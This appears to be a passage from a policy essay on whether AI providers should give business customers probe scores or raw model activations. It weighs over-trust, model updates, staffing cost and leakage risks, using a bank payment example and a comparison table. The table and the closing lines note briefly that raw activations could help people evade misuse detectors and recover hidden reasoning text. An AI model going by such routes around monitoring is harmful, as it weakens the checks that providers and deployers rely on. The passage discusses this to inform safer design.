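A score can make a system less safe if the customer drops another check because of it. Suppose 100 of the bank's 10,000 daily payments are wrong, and employees who review every payment catch 60 of them. The bank then gets a probe that flags 70 of the 100 and has employees review only flagged payments. If they still catch 60% of the wrong payments they review, they now catch 42, so 18 more wrong payments go out every day even though the probe works as advertised.

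Stanley worries most about tools that describe activations in words, because an explanation that seems to come from inside the model can create a false sense of certainty. Stanley recommends treating such explanations as hypotheses to test. OpenAI similarly tells customers to treat an alert's category as a concern to investigate. No published study seems to examine how businesses behave when they receive a probe score, so the size of this danger is unknown.

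Customers may trust a probe's score too much. Providers could reduce this risk by publishing the share of mistakes that each probe misses, measured on the customer's own examples. Withholding the score wouldn't remove the risk, since customers can also trust a text classifier too much. If providers shared raw activations, customers would build their own detectors, and some would test them badly or not at all.

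A provider might also worry about being held responsible for a payment it had scored as safe. No provider seems to have given this reason publicly. A contract could leave the final decision to the bank, as OpenAI already implies when it tells developers in its documentation to keep human approval for consequential actions.

### Updates and cost

Detectors have to be rebuilt for each new model. If providers shared raw activations, every customer would have to rebuild its own detectors, and a provider with thousands of customers might feel pressure to delay improvements. If the provider shared scores instead, it would do most of the rebuilding once, though it would have to run the old and new models side by side for a while.

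The extra computation is a weak objection to providing scores, because Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe adds almost nothing to the model's own computation. Staff time is a more serious objection. Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards for outside access need experienced people whom AI companies may not have or be able to spare. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. That could work for a few evaluators, but thousands of customers would need an automated service. The provider could charge for it, though nobody has published an estimate of its running cost.

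### Which objections apply to which design

| Objection | Raw activations | Scores from the provider's server |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the model's design | Shows the width immediately | Small risk if the provider limits the number of probes |
| Reveals hidden text | Serious, with no good defense yet | Very small with one score per payment |
| Helps others copy the model | Unknown | Probably adds little to the text |
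| Helps people avoid detection | Customers could build their own copies of misuse detectors | Serious for misuse detectors, much less so for the deployer's own risks |
| Changes with each model | Every customer starts again | Provider retrains, and the customer rechecks |
| Customers trust it too much | Yes | Yes |
| Costs too much | Heavy data traffic | Little computing, but staff time |

Customers could recover hidden text from raw activations, which is reason enough for providers not to offer them as a standard product. Vetting would reduce the number of people who could try this, but a provider that hides reasoning traces from customers has no reason to hand them over in another form. Sharing raw activations would also expose the model's design and make the provider lose control over misuse detectors. None of these objections rules out giving deployers a limited number of scores about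 their own risks.

Over-trust, model updates and staff costs are problems for both designs. They are reasons to offer scores carefully, with error rates, version numbers and notice of changes, but weak reasons to refuse. OpenAI already accepts the same problems with the moderation scores it sends to customers.
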